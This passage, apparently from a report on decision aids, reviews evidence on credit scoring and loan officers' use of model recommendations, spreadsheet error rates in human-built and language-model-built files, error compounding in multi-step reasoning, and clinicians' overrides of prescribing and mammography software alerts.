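A score can also change which loans a company offers and on what terms. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, studied a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. After the company adopted automated scoring, its profit per loan rose by roughly $1,000.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin 2009), an earlier draft, explains where the added profit came from. Before June 2001, staff at each dealership judged applicants informally, and every buyer had to make a down payment of at least $600. Afterwards, headquarters set the minimum down payment by credit score, up to $1,500 for the riskiest applicants, and let safer applicants borrow more for better cars. The share of high-risk applicants who bought a car fell by more than half,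 and the default rate among those who did buy fell from 70 to 62 percent. Safer applicants bought about as often as before but took larger loans, at interest rates near 30 percent. Profit per loan rose by similar amounts in both groups.

The change looks better when measured by profit per loan than by profit per applicant. Among the riskiest applicants, profit per applicant fell slightly, because the company turned away business that had been profitable on average. Einav and colleagues found a gain, of about $105 per applicant, only after subtracting the company's estimate of $1,000 for the cost of selling and collecting each loan. Higher prices also contributed to profit. The company paid $431 more than before for the cars that safer buyers chose, but charged these buyers $1,125 more. The score helped the company find customers who could pay more, which is different from judging risk more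 accurately.

The main objection is that the study compares one year with another and has no similar lender without a score, so something else could have raised profits in the second year. The economy probably didn't, since unemployment rose and adjusting for local conditions made the estimated gain larger. Profits also rose at every dealership, so a local event such as a competitor's closing could hardly explain the whole gain. But the study can't separate the effect of the score from that of the new rules that came with it. A company whose dealers had the same scores but were free to ignore them might have gained much less.

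Before scoring, the top third of dealerships earned about $1,000 more per sale than the bottom third. In the published article's analysis, scoring narrowed this gap, which suggests the score made up for poor judgment at the weaker dealerships. There was little sign of narrowing in the 2009 draft, so this result probably depends more on the method of analysis than the rise in profit does.

### Mortgages approved ten days sooner

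The best evidence on speed comes from American mortgages. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary lenders with those whose whole application process was online. The researchers classified 135 lenders by starting an application with each and noting whether they could get a preliminary approval without talking to anyone. The online lenders' software collected bank statements and tax returns electronically, checked them against other records and flagged inconsistencies, but human underwriters still worked on the loans.

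The online lenders took about ten days less from application to closing, a reduction of 20 percent. They saved more time on refinancing than on home purchases, perhaps because a purchase always requires a local appraisal. When applications doubled nationwide, processing took 13.5 days longer at ordinary lenders but only 7.5 days longer at online ones.

Fast processing can be a sign of careless lending. Fuster and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, before the financial crisis, lenders processed risky non-prime mortgages fastest, and borrowers later defaulted on these in very large numbers. The researchers therefore looked at defaults on government-insured loans to people with small down payments and low credit scores. Default rates were about 25 percent lower at the online lenders, even after adjusting for credit scores.

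Borrowers chose their own lenders, however, and organized people who send their documents promptly may prefer to apply online. The researchers compared similar loans in the same neighborhood and month, and the online lenders' speed advantage tended to grow as the researchers controlled for more characteristics. Online lenders had also gained the most business where ordinary lenders had been slow, the opposite of what one would expect if they had only attracted the quick cases. These checks make the difference in speed fairly convincing. Differences between borrowers that the data don't show could more easily explain the lower default rate.

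The study compares whole companies, so it can't show which part of the technology saved the ten days. Most of the automated steps were for gathering and checking documents. A bank that gives its officers an AI advisor but still waits for borrowers to mail in their tax returns should not expect to save as much time.

### Letting lenders adjust the model

In a fourth study, *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) made it easier for lenders who already had a model to depart from it. They worked with a company that recommends credit limits to suppliers, who lend to their customers by letting them pay later. The average supplier on the platform had over 7,000 customers, too many to assess one by one. The company's model estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time and turned the estimate into a recommended limit.

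*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives details of the experiment. At the end of November 2018, about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, received an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. They were told to use it if they had private information about a customer. Over the next three months, they deviated further from the recommendations than the other suppliers did, but the total they lent did not measurably change. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

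Late payments then fell about 13 percent more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Nearly all the improvement came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the others with public companies or with private ones that had social media accounts. Where many suppliers were competing for the same customer, the slider led to more late payments. Some suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win orders.

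This trial tested the effect of inviting suppliers to use more judgment, and did not compare people with a model on its own. Suppliers without the slider could also deviate from the recommended limits, sometimes with a senior manager's approval, and amounts lent differed from those limits by 62 percent on average. The platform didn't save slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from later lending. They followed payments for only two months and had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Orders reportedly grew 68 percent more among suppliers with the slider, but it is hard to believe that a small change to a screen had such a large effect.

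Another randomized experiment, reported in *Rise of the Machines*, seems to point the other way. It compared car loans decided by an algorithm with those decided by human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had 6.8 percent fewer defaults. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

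The two results are compatible if a case can be hard for different reasons. A complicated car loan requires an underwriter to combine many recorded facts, a task that Dawes's judges also did badly. A small private customer with no public profile is hard to assess because important facts are missing from the record, and a supplier who talks to the owner every week may know them. Motives also differed, and the algorithm's advantage was larger at cut-offs where underwriters had more to gain from approving a bad loan. People are therefore likely to add most to a model when they have relevant information it lacks and no incentive to misuse their discretion.

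### What happens when people act on the score

A model learns from past loans, which lenders chose and handled in a particular way. If lenders change their behavior because of the model, the same score can come to indicate a different chance of default. This risk grew in the United States as more lenders sold their mortgages in large bundles to investors, a practice called securitization. Investors could see a borrower's credit score but not what a loan officer had noticed. Bhidé (2017) argues that limiting the information lenders use makes such sales easier, because buyers worry less that the seller knows more than they do.

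In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) studied a rule of thumb in the mortgage market that made low-documentation loans much easier to sell if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Loans just above that line defaulted 10 to 25 percent more often than loans just below it (for example, 11 or 12 in 100 instead of 10), even though people who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had investigated borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. The pattern appeared only where an investigation could have uncovered soft information.

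Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, objected that 620 was also a cut-off for the lenders' own checks. The large government-sponsored mortgage companies had advised lenders to check applicants who scored below it more closely, and lenders may have followed this advice whether or not they meant to sell the loan. In parts of the market, defaults jumped at the cut-off even though the chance of a loan being sold did not. This is a serious objection to blaming securitization. But under either explanation, lenders looked less closely at people just above 620, and those people defaulted more often than people just below it.

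**A default model that became inaccurate.** Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure*, showed how a change in the way lenders screen applicants can undermine a model. Suppose that 100 applicants have the same good score, but 20 of them have a problem that only a conversation would reveal, such as a job about to end. Of these 20, 40 percent would default, compared with 5 percent of the others. While officers turn the 20 away, a model trained on the approved loans predicts a 5 percent default rate for this score. If officers stop asking and approve everyone, 12 percent default, although nothing in the applicants' recorded data has changed.

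Rajan and colleagues studied securitized subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitization grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates by the facts they reported to investors and ignored the unreported, or soft, information. A default model fitted to the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, predicted too few defaults in the later years. The errors were systematically worse for borrowers about whom soft information mattered most. A general fall in house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, does not easily account for that pattern, although it would cause defaults that no model fitted to good years would predict.

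**Risk estimates that set a bank's own capital requirement.** As with Value at Risk, supervisors eventually let banks use their own models to set the capital they had to hold against ordinary loans. Lower risk estimates reduced the capital requirement, which gave banks a reason to prefer low estimates. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German banks, which moved their loans to the new system in stages after 2007. During the transition, a bank's own estimates therefore affected its capital requirement for some loans but not others.

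For loans where the banks' estimates counted, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted. The banks did not choose at random which loans to move first, and the financial crisis that soon followed would have made even honest forecasts too low. But banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the new system, even though they had reported lower risk for them. Their lending staff apparently knew that these borrowers were riskier than the official estimates implied.

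A loan officer can distort a score more directly by changing the information entered into it. Paravisini and Schoar cite research by Berg, Puri and Rocholl showing that officers did this at a lender that paid them by the number of loans and decided applications by score alone. In the Colombian trial, by contrast, the score's ability to predict default did not measurably weaken. Committees there could still overrule the score, and officers' pay also depended on repayment. But the pilot lasted only four months, and a score that includes an officer's impression of how organized a business is would be easy to inflate once officers learned what raised it.

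### What recent field studies of AI test

No published field trial seems to have tracked repayment on loans made by officers who consulted a language model. The newest studies are about AI that recommends a decision, which is closer to a credit score than to a language model. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. This is promising, because simply telling students to check an automated aid did little to help them on Skitka's flight task. Loan officers have more information to check a recommendation against, and more time to check it.

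Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender to small businesses in China. People made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them from 2021. Since mid-2023, officers have seen the model's recommendation when deciding, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides on the study. Officers added more profit beyond the model's recommendations when they used soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. *AI-assisted Lending*, a discussant's commentary, lists the kinds of soft information officers wrote down, including a business's prospects, support from the owner's family and the explanation for a lawsuit. These findings fit the results of the slider trial. But the lender did not introduce its three systems at random, and the economy changed between 2016 and 2023.

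Neither study tests what is new about an AI advisor. An officer can tell a language model, in ordinary words, how the owner explains a lawsuit, and no credit score could use that explanation. The model could reduce the officer's advantage in soft information or help the officer weigh that information properly. The result will partly depend on whether the officer reports the explanation accurately, because the model can't visit the business.

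Language models also make assessments easier to game. Suppose a model rates a weak application acceptable one time in ten, depending on how the officer words the question. If the answers are independent, an officer who tries ten wordings has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one favorable answer, and can put only that one in the file. Applicants can also use a language model to write the kind of clear, detailed business plan that may once have indicated a careful owner. A lender whose model was trained on older plans would be in the same position as the investors who relied on credit scores after officers had stopped asking questions.

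A trial could copy the Colombian design by showing some committees an AI advisor's assessment at the start and others only after they had recorded an interim decision. It should also include one group that records an interim decision and receives no assessment, and another that receives an ordinary credit score. Four months would be long enough to measure the effect on undecided cases, but probably too short for officers and applicants to learn what earns a favorable assessment.

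## Audits of spreadsheets

A company can use a spreadsheet with a wrong formula for years without noticing, whereas a lender learns that a loan was bad when the borrower stops paying. Researchers have counted spreadsheet errors in two ways. In laboratory experiments, people build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer, so researchers can identify every mistake that changes the result. In field audits, researchers or accountants examine spreadsheets that organizations already use. These audits are more realistic, but the auditors have no known answers to check against. Many studies of both kinds report a cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error.

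### Laboratory tasks and working files

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) includes the text of the Wall Task, one of the easiest laboratory problems, which Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii helped design. Students calculate a bid to build a brick wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. Two workers will need three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20 percent for benefits. Brick costs $2 per cubic foot, and the bid must add 30 percent for profit. The correct bid is $1,372.80. A student who forgets the second worker will bid $998.40, less than the $1,056 the job would cost.

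*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that 35 percent of 102 undergraduates got this task wrong, as did 24 percent of 17 MBA students with considerable experience building spreadsheets. The difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the experiments Panko reviewed, about a thousand people built 1,170 spreadsheets. Most had only 25 to 50 cells, but 51 percent contained errors. Cell error rates were at least 1 to 2 percent.

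In the field audits covered by the same review, auditors found errors in only 24 percent of 367 working files, but in 91 percent of the 54 files examined since 1997. Panko attributes the higher rate to better auditing methods. The definition of an error also affects the rates, because 273 of the 367 files came from a single British tax audit that reported only errors large enough to raise the tax bill.

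Panko later averaged the more recent audits and found errors in 94 percent of files and 5.2 percent of cells. Both figures are widely quoted. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) showed that the 5.2 percent figure is weak. It comes from 43 files, 30 of them project-finance models whose auditors had questioned 6.9 percent of the formulas. The questioned formulas were not necessarily wrong, and the models were first versions that the developers revised about six times before finishing. Without these 30 models, the average falls to about 1.3 percent.

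The same team found a similar rate in its own audit of 50 working files, between 0.8 and 1.8 percent of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. This may be too low because the auditors could not talk to the people who built the files, so they accepted any suspicious formula they could not be sure was wrong. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that they averaged only 3.25 hours per file. If they caught 60 percent of the errors, as people inspecting spreadsheets alone typically do in experiments, the true rate would be about 1.3 to 3 percent.

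*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) describes a second audit, in which 25 volunteers from five organizations each supplied a spreadsheet and reviewed every suspected error with the auditors. Of the 381 issues the auditors raised, 117 turned out to be errors. If the same share of the questions about the project-finance models had been errors, the rate there would have been about 2 percent instead of 6.9 percent.

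| Audit | Files | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax audit, 1992 | 273 | A mistake that meant more tax was due | 11% of files |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | A result off by at least 5% | 91% of files |
| Project-finance models | 30 | A question about a first version | 6.9% of unique formulas |
| Powell's first audit | 50 | A mistake the auditors were sure of without asking the developer | 0.8–1.8% of formula cells |
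| Powell's second audit | 25 | A mistake established in discussion with the developer | 64% of files |

The choice of files also affects the result. Powell's volunteers picked their own files and were asked for ones they understood well, so the auditors may not have seen the worst files in these organizations. Quality still varied widely. The five files from a small consulting firm had no errors, while two files from another organization had 22 and 44, together more than half of the total. More important files were not better built. A staffing schedule for a medical practice was nearly perfect, but the auditors found a financial firm's spreadsheets for billions of dollars in taxes hard to understand and prone to error.

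No audit of this kind can find every mistake. Auditors usually cannot check the data, because hardly anyone records where the numbers came from. They also cannot tell from the file alone whether its builder misunderstood the problem, and Powell and colleagues think such mistakes may do the most harm.

### From one cell to the whole spreadsheet

A low cell error rate can still mean that most spreadsheets are wrong. Let *c* be the chance that any one formula contains an error, and let the final figure depend on *n* formulas. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − *c*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

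chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

If *c* is 3 percent and *n* is 100, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent.

| Cell error rate | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 53% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every cell. But people copy formulas, so one mistake can spread. In Powell's first audit, each mistake affected about ten cells on average, according to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009). If a file has 1,000 formula cells and a 1 percent error rate, and the errors are independent, it almost certainly contains at least one. If the cells instead form 100 copied blocks of ten, and each block is entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of any error drops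 to 63 percent. For this reason, Panko's later calculations count only formulas that are not copies.

Errors also concentrate in certain files. If half of a company's 100-formula spreadsheets had no errors and the rest had a cell error rate of 6 percent, the average rate would be 3 percent. Only about half of the spreadsheets would contain an error, compared with 95 percent if every spreadsheet had the 3 percent rate.

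Many spreadsheet errors have little or no effect on results. In Powell's second audit, 47 of the 117 errors had no effect on any result, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right number. The auditors could calculate a percentage effect for 66 of the others. Of those 66, another 47 changed the result by less than 10 percent, and four changed it by more than 100 percent. The largest error exceeded $100 million.

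Even a wrong result may leave the decision unchanged. A company that requires a 10 percent return will build a new plant whether its spreadsheet shows 14 percent or 15. But a harmless error can cause harm later. A formula that refers to the wrong cell gives the right result only while that cell and the correct one hold the same value, and a planner doing what-if analysis may change one of them.

### How sure the builders are

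In *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets* (Brown and Gould, 1987), nine experienced users each built three spreadsheets. Later accounts put the share with errors at either 44 or 63 percent, which would be 12 or 17 of the 27 spreadsheets. Panko (2016) explains in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that only the higher figure counts omissions. All nine users made at least one error, yet on average they rated themselves "quite confident", the fourth point on a five-point scale.

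Such a rating can't show how overconfident people are, so Panko asked for percentages instead. In the first of two experiments reported in 2003, business students built a two-year income statement and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. The 35 who worked alone estimated 18 percent on average, but 86 percent of them had made an error. When Panko later told one class the results and asked who thought they had done the task correctly, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands. Another 45 students worked in groups of three. They estimated a 13 percent chance of error, and 27 percent of the groups made one. The groups were about as confident as the individuals, so they were better calibrated mainly because they made fewer errors.

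In the second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets, and 28 of them first read a warning that 80 percent of earlier students had got one task wrong and 40 percent the other. Before starting, the warned students put their chance of error at 56 percent on average, compared with 37 percent for the rest. Seven of the warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27. That is encouraging for a measure that takes so little effort, but a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 13, and three-quarters of the warned students still got at least one spreadsheet wrong.

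Building the spreadsheets made students more confident. Across both groups, their average estimate of the chance of error fell from 49 percent beforehand to 38 percent afterwards. Panko suggests that finding and fixing some mistakes makes people more confident, although they cannot know how many they have missed.

The students also failed to see how errors add up. They estimated a 12.5 percent chance of error in a single cell, which is far too high. At that rate, a spreadsheet with 25 formulas would contain an error more than 96 percent of the time, but none of the students thought the chance of an error in their own spreadsheet was anywhere near that high.

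### Inspecting every formula

Spreadsheet inspectors check a spreadsheet cell by cell, much as programmers read each other's code line by line in a code inspection. Panko reports that across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60 percent of the errors. Experience with spreadsheets seems to help little. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes an experiment in which experienced users found no more errors than inexperienced ones, though certified accountants found slightly more than MBA students.

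Inspectors find some types of error much more often than others. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, estimates that they find 85 to 99 percent of slips such as mistyped numbers and 40 to 60 percent of wrong formulas, but almost no modeling errors, such as leaving out a cost or misunderstanding the requirements. An omission is hard to see because every cell in the file may be correct. Participants in Skitka's flight experiments had the same difficulty when the automated aid gave no message.

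Groups find more errors than individuals, but the improvement is smaller than one might expect. In an experiment by Panko, groups of three found 83 percent of the errors, and the benefit came only from combining what the members had already found separately. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reports a figure of 81 percent from pooling the findings of every possible trio of students who had worked alone. Three people who each found 60 percent of the errors independently would together find about 94 percent, so inspectors apparently tend to miss the same errors.

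Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 independent formulas, a 3 percent cell error rate, and errors that are all equally easy to find. One inspector who finds and corrects 60 percent of the errors reduces the chance that any remain from 95 to 70 percent. A group that corrects 83 percent reduces it to 40 percent but needs at least three times as much staff time as the single inspector.

Most spreadsheet builders do much less. They look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable, which Panko compares to drinking whiskey for a cold, a popular remedy that does not work. He may be a little harsh, since a quick look can catch a result that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. But it can miss an incorrect bid of $998.40 for a brick wall, because that amount seems reasonable.

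### Spreadsheets built by language models

Tests of language models show a similar gap between individual cells and whole files. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score. When it built financial models, it scored about 90 percent on individual changes but got only 34 percent of the tasks right from start to finish. When it had to repair faulty spreadsheets, the figures were 50 and 12 percent.

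Larger and more complex spreadsheets are harder for models. On one file in *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) covering 152 companies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82 percent correctly.

More recent models still make many errors on hard professional work. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on professionals' questions about complete workbooks. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gave a fully correct answer in 38.3 percent of attempts. Ordinary questions should be easier, because the professionals based theirs on work where models had already failed them. The grading was also strict, since an answer had to meet every criterion for its question, about 11 on average. One model, asked about rents, left out three leases that qualified only because the tenant could end them early. The early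 termination options were on another sheet, where a filter hid one of the three.

The types of error that remain probably matter more than the scores. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), the best AI agent solved 59 percent of the harder financial modeling tasks. Some failures were construction mistakes, as when one agent recorded a payroll tax payment as money coming in and another modeled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46. Stronger agents made far fewer such mistakes, but they misread tasks and made errors of professional judgment as often as weaker ones. These misreadings and errors of judgment resemble Panko's modeling errors, which human inspectors almost never find. As agents improve, users may therefore face fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them.

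The output of language models also varies from one attempt to the next. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, gave the Wall Task to a spreadsheet tool based on GPT-4o, which sometimes did excellently and sometimes poorly. On a simpler problem, the tool once filled a column with correct numbers instead of formulas, so entering new prices would not have changed the results. Newer models should do better on small tasks like these. But as long as repeated requests produce different files, a company can't inspect one and assume that the next will be equally good.

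Model-built spreadsheets may also have fewer but more widespread errors. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) suggests that a correct AI-generated formula may be right everywhere it is reused. By the same reasoning, an error in a formula will be repeated each time it is reused. The compounding formula would then overstate how many files have errors and understate the damage in each faulty file.

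### Long chains of steps

An AI advisor may take dozens of steps to analyze a set of accounts. If each of *N* steps has a chance *e* of error, the chance of a right answer is (1 − *e*)^*N*, the same calculation as for spreadsheet cells. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), this formula is exact if errors are independent, each step has the same error rate, and the answer is right only when every step is right. The formula therefore fits best when an advisor copies figures from many separate documents and adds them up without rechecking earlier steps.

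It fits poorly when a few steps are much harder than the rest. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token had a 1 percent chance of error, an answer of 100 tokens would be right only 37 percent of the time, yet models write coherent documents many pages long. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) explains this by separating a small number of key tokens from the many that the context makes nearly certain. Applied to steps, with *k* hard ones among *N*, the chance of a right answer becomes

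(1 − *e*₁)^*k* × (1 − *e*₂)^(*N* − *k*)

where *e*₁ is the error rate on hard steps and *e*₂ the rate on easy ones. For an analysis of 100 steps, a 3 percent error rate throughout gives a 5 percent chance of success. If only five steps have that error rate and the other 95 each fail one time in 10,000, the chance is 85 percent.

The formula also fails when a model corrects itself, because an early mistake no longer has to make the answer wrong. If a model fixed 90 percent of its errors as it went, a 3 percent error rate would fall to 0.3 percent, and the chance of getting 100 steps right would rise from 5 to 74 percent. But the model may also change right steps to wrong ones. If it did this to 1 percent of them, the chance would fall to 28 percent.

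Repairing 90 percent of errors is a demanding standard. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and fixing it. A model that succeeded 80 percent of the time at each stage would repair only about half of its errors. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that models often struggle to correct themselves without outside information. In its own tests, however, having a model reconsider low-confidence steps improved results overall.

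Spreadsheets provide some of this outside information. The two sides of a balance sheet must match, a broken formula displays an error message, and last year's total can be checked against the published accounts. An agent can use such checks to catch many of its own construction errors, but not to find out that it has misread the request. A model that misreads one request in five can be right at most 80 percent of the time, however few steps it takes and however careful its arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes taking the most common of several answers as a remedy, but this won't help if most of the attempts misread the request in the same way.

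### Whether users check

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69 percent of 16 Excel users said they double-checked AI calculations by hand, and 75 percent worried about missing errors they would have caught if they had done the work themselves. In *TableTalk* (2025), by contrast, participants did very little testing of the spreadsheets they built with two AI tools, although evaluators later found formula errors in the output of both. The studies involved different people and tools, so they don't show that users exaggerate how much they check. But a manager who wants to know whether employees check their spreadsheets should observe them as well as ask them.

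The layout of a spreadsheet affects how much effort it takes to check. *MBABench* (2026) points out that a model can put an entire calculation into one cell, which a busy manager will find hard to verify. If the calculation is spread over ten labeled rows, the manager can check one figure at a time, and the effort theory predicts that more managers would do so.

A neat layout can also discourage checking. In an earlier experiment that Panko describes, people had much more confidence in a long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in shorter or untidier ones, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. Language models can produce long, tidy files in minutes. Explanations don't reliably prevent misplaced trust either. In one study that *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites, explanations made people accept more AI recommendations, whether right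 or wrong.

Code inspection usually begins with a meeting at which the author explains what the program is supposed to do, because inspectors who don't know the requirements can't notice when one is missing. An employee who asks a model for a finished spreadsheet may never have worked out the requirements in detail. Before asking for the spreadsheet, the employee can list the facts and costs it must include, and then check the finished file for each one. For the brick wall, listing "two workers" would have prompted the reader to look for the second worker.

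## Records of systems in daily use in hospitals and courts

Most trials end within a year, but a hospital's ordering software keeps recording every alert and what the prescriber did next. Such records cover millions of ordinary decisions by people who never volunteered for a study. But because nobody chose at random who would get the tool, the records don't show what the same people would have done without it.

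### What a high override rate means

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts in prescribing software. Clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of the alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers who checked the patients' charts often agreed with the clinicians. They judged 63 to 100 percent of overrides of drug-allergy alerts appropriate, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. For alerts about interactions between drugs, the figure ranged from 0 to 95 percent.

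Such a wide range probably reflects the reviewers' standards as much as the prescribers' behavior. Two of the studies covered outpatient care in the same three years, but reviewers accepted 12 percent of the overrides of interaction alerts in one and 68 percent in the other. The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight and colleagues, 2013), even though that study examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The 158 overrides that reviewers rejected put patients at greater risk, most often of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

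An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts deserved a response. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied 382 alerts from a hospital emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and decided whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded well.

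| | Doctor changed the order | Doctor overrode the alert | Reviewers could not judge the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Alert not relevant | 8 | 340 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 21 | 355 | 6 | 382 |

The doctors overrode 93 percent of the alerts, including more than half of those that mattered. A perfect doctor, overriding only the 354 irrelevant alerts, would also have overridden 93 percent, so a manager could not have told the two apart from the override rate alone. The manager would also have been wrong to blame these doctors for most of their overrides, because most of the alerts they overrode were irrelevant.

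Park and colleagues picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably better than these. The study left out drug interactions, and its three reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant.

The hospital's own log overstated how often doctors followed the alerts. It counted an alert as followed if the doctor cancelled the order, even if the doctor placed the same order again later. Doctors did so within 48 hours after at least 155 of the 182 alerts in the sample that the log listed as followed. The trial of a hard stop for warfarin counted success as no new order within ten minutes, so it could have missed later repeat orders.

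The reasons clinicians record for overriding alerts are often little help to an auditor. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software in two Saudi hospitals issued more than three alerts for every medication ordered for an inpatient. Clinicians overrode 95 percent of alerts, and for 38 percent they gave no reason. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, one of the most common reasons was "will monitor". An auditor would have to search the laboratory records to find out whether the clinician did.

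### More alerts, fewer responses

Hospitals usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alerts after receiving too many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for it. Clinicians may be too overloaded to pick out the useful alerts, or they may grow used to alerts they see often. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccinations and nearly 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

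The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the following months, although in an earlier study the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

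If each additional reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30 percent, adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose clinicians accept 20 percent of reminders when each visit brings three, or 0.60 per visit. With four, they would accept 14 percent, or 0.56 per visit. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, but Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians. They also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of their reminders, which does not fit well with overload as the explanation.

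The clinicians in New York accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts. In the practices that Slight and colleagues studied, where the hospitals had tried to screen out unimportant warnings, clinicians accepted 40 percent. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an even more selective alert, a warning about common painkillers that appeared only if a genetic test had shown that the patient broke them down slowly. Clinicians accepted 63 percent of 2,361 such alerts, and the yearly figure stayed between 60 and 66 percent from 2020 to 2024. The published totals imply that they accepted about 96 percent when the patient had no earlier record of taking such a painkiller, but only 40 percent when there was a record, which can give the clinician information that the genetic test does not.

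These comparisons involve different hospitals and dangers, but they suggest that clinicians keep responding to alerts that are usually worth reading. If an AI advisor adds six cautions to every answer, its users may learn to skip them all, including any important ones.

### Mammography software that insurers paid for

A log can show overrides but not a loss of accuracy. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to recheck. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use a few years later. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

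Early studies had been encouraging. Freer and Ulissey (2001) read 12,860 mammograms, first without the software's marks and then with them. They found 41 cancers on the first reading and eight more after seeing the marks, a gain of nearly 20 percent. But radiologists who know they will get a second look may read less carefully the first time. The procedure also let the marks add suspicions but not remove them, whereas in a busy clinic a radiologist might drop a correct suspicion because the software had marked nothing there.

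Other early tests ran the software on cancers that radiologists had missed, and it marked most of them. These tests showed little about how hard it would be to notice a useful mark among the false ones. Suppose the software puts two false marks on each woman's mammograms, and a radiologist working alone would miss one cancer per 1,000 women. Even if the software marks every missed cancer, the radiologist must dismiss about 2,000 false marks for each one that reveals a cancer they would have missed.

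Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared records from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the mammography software during the study. After those seven adopted it, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and biopsies rose by about 20 percent. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but this increase could easily have been due to chance. Defenders of the software could reply that radiologists were still learning to use it and that most mammograms were then on film.

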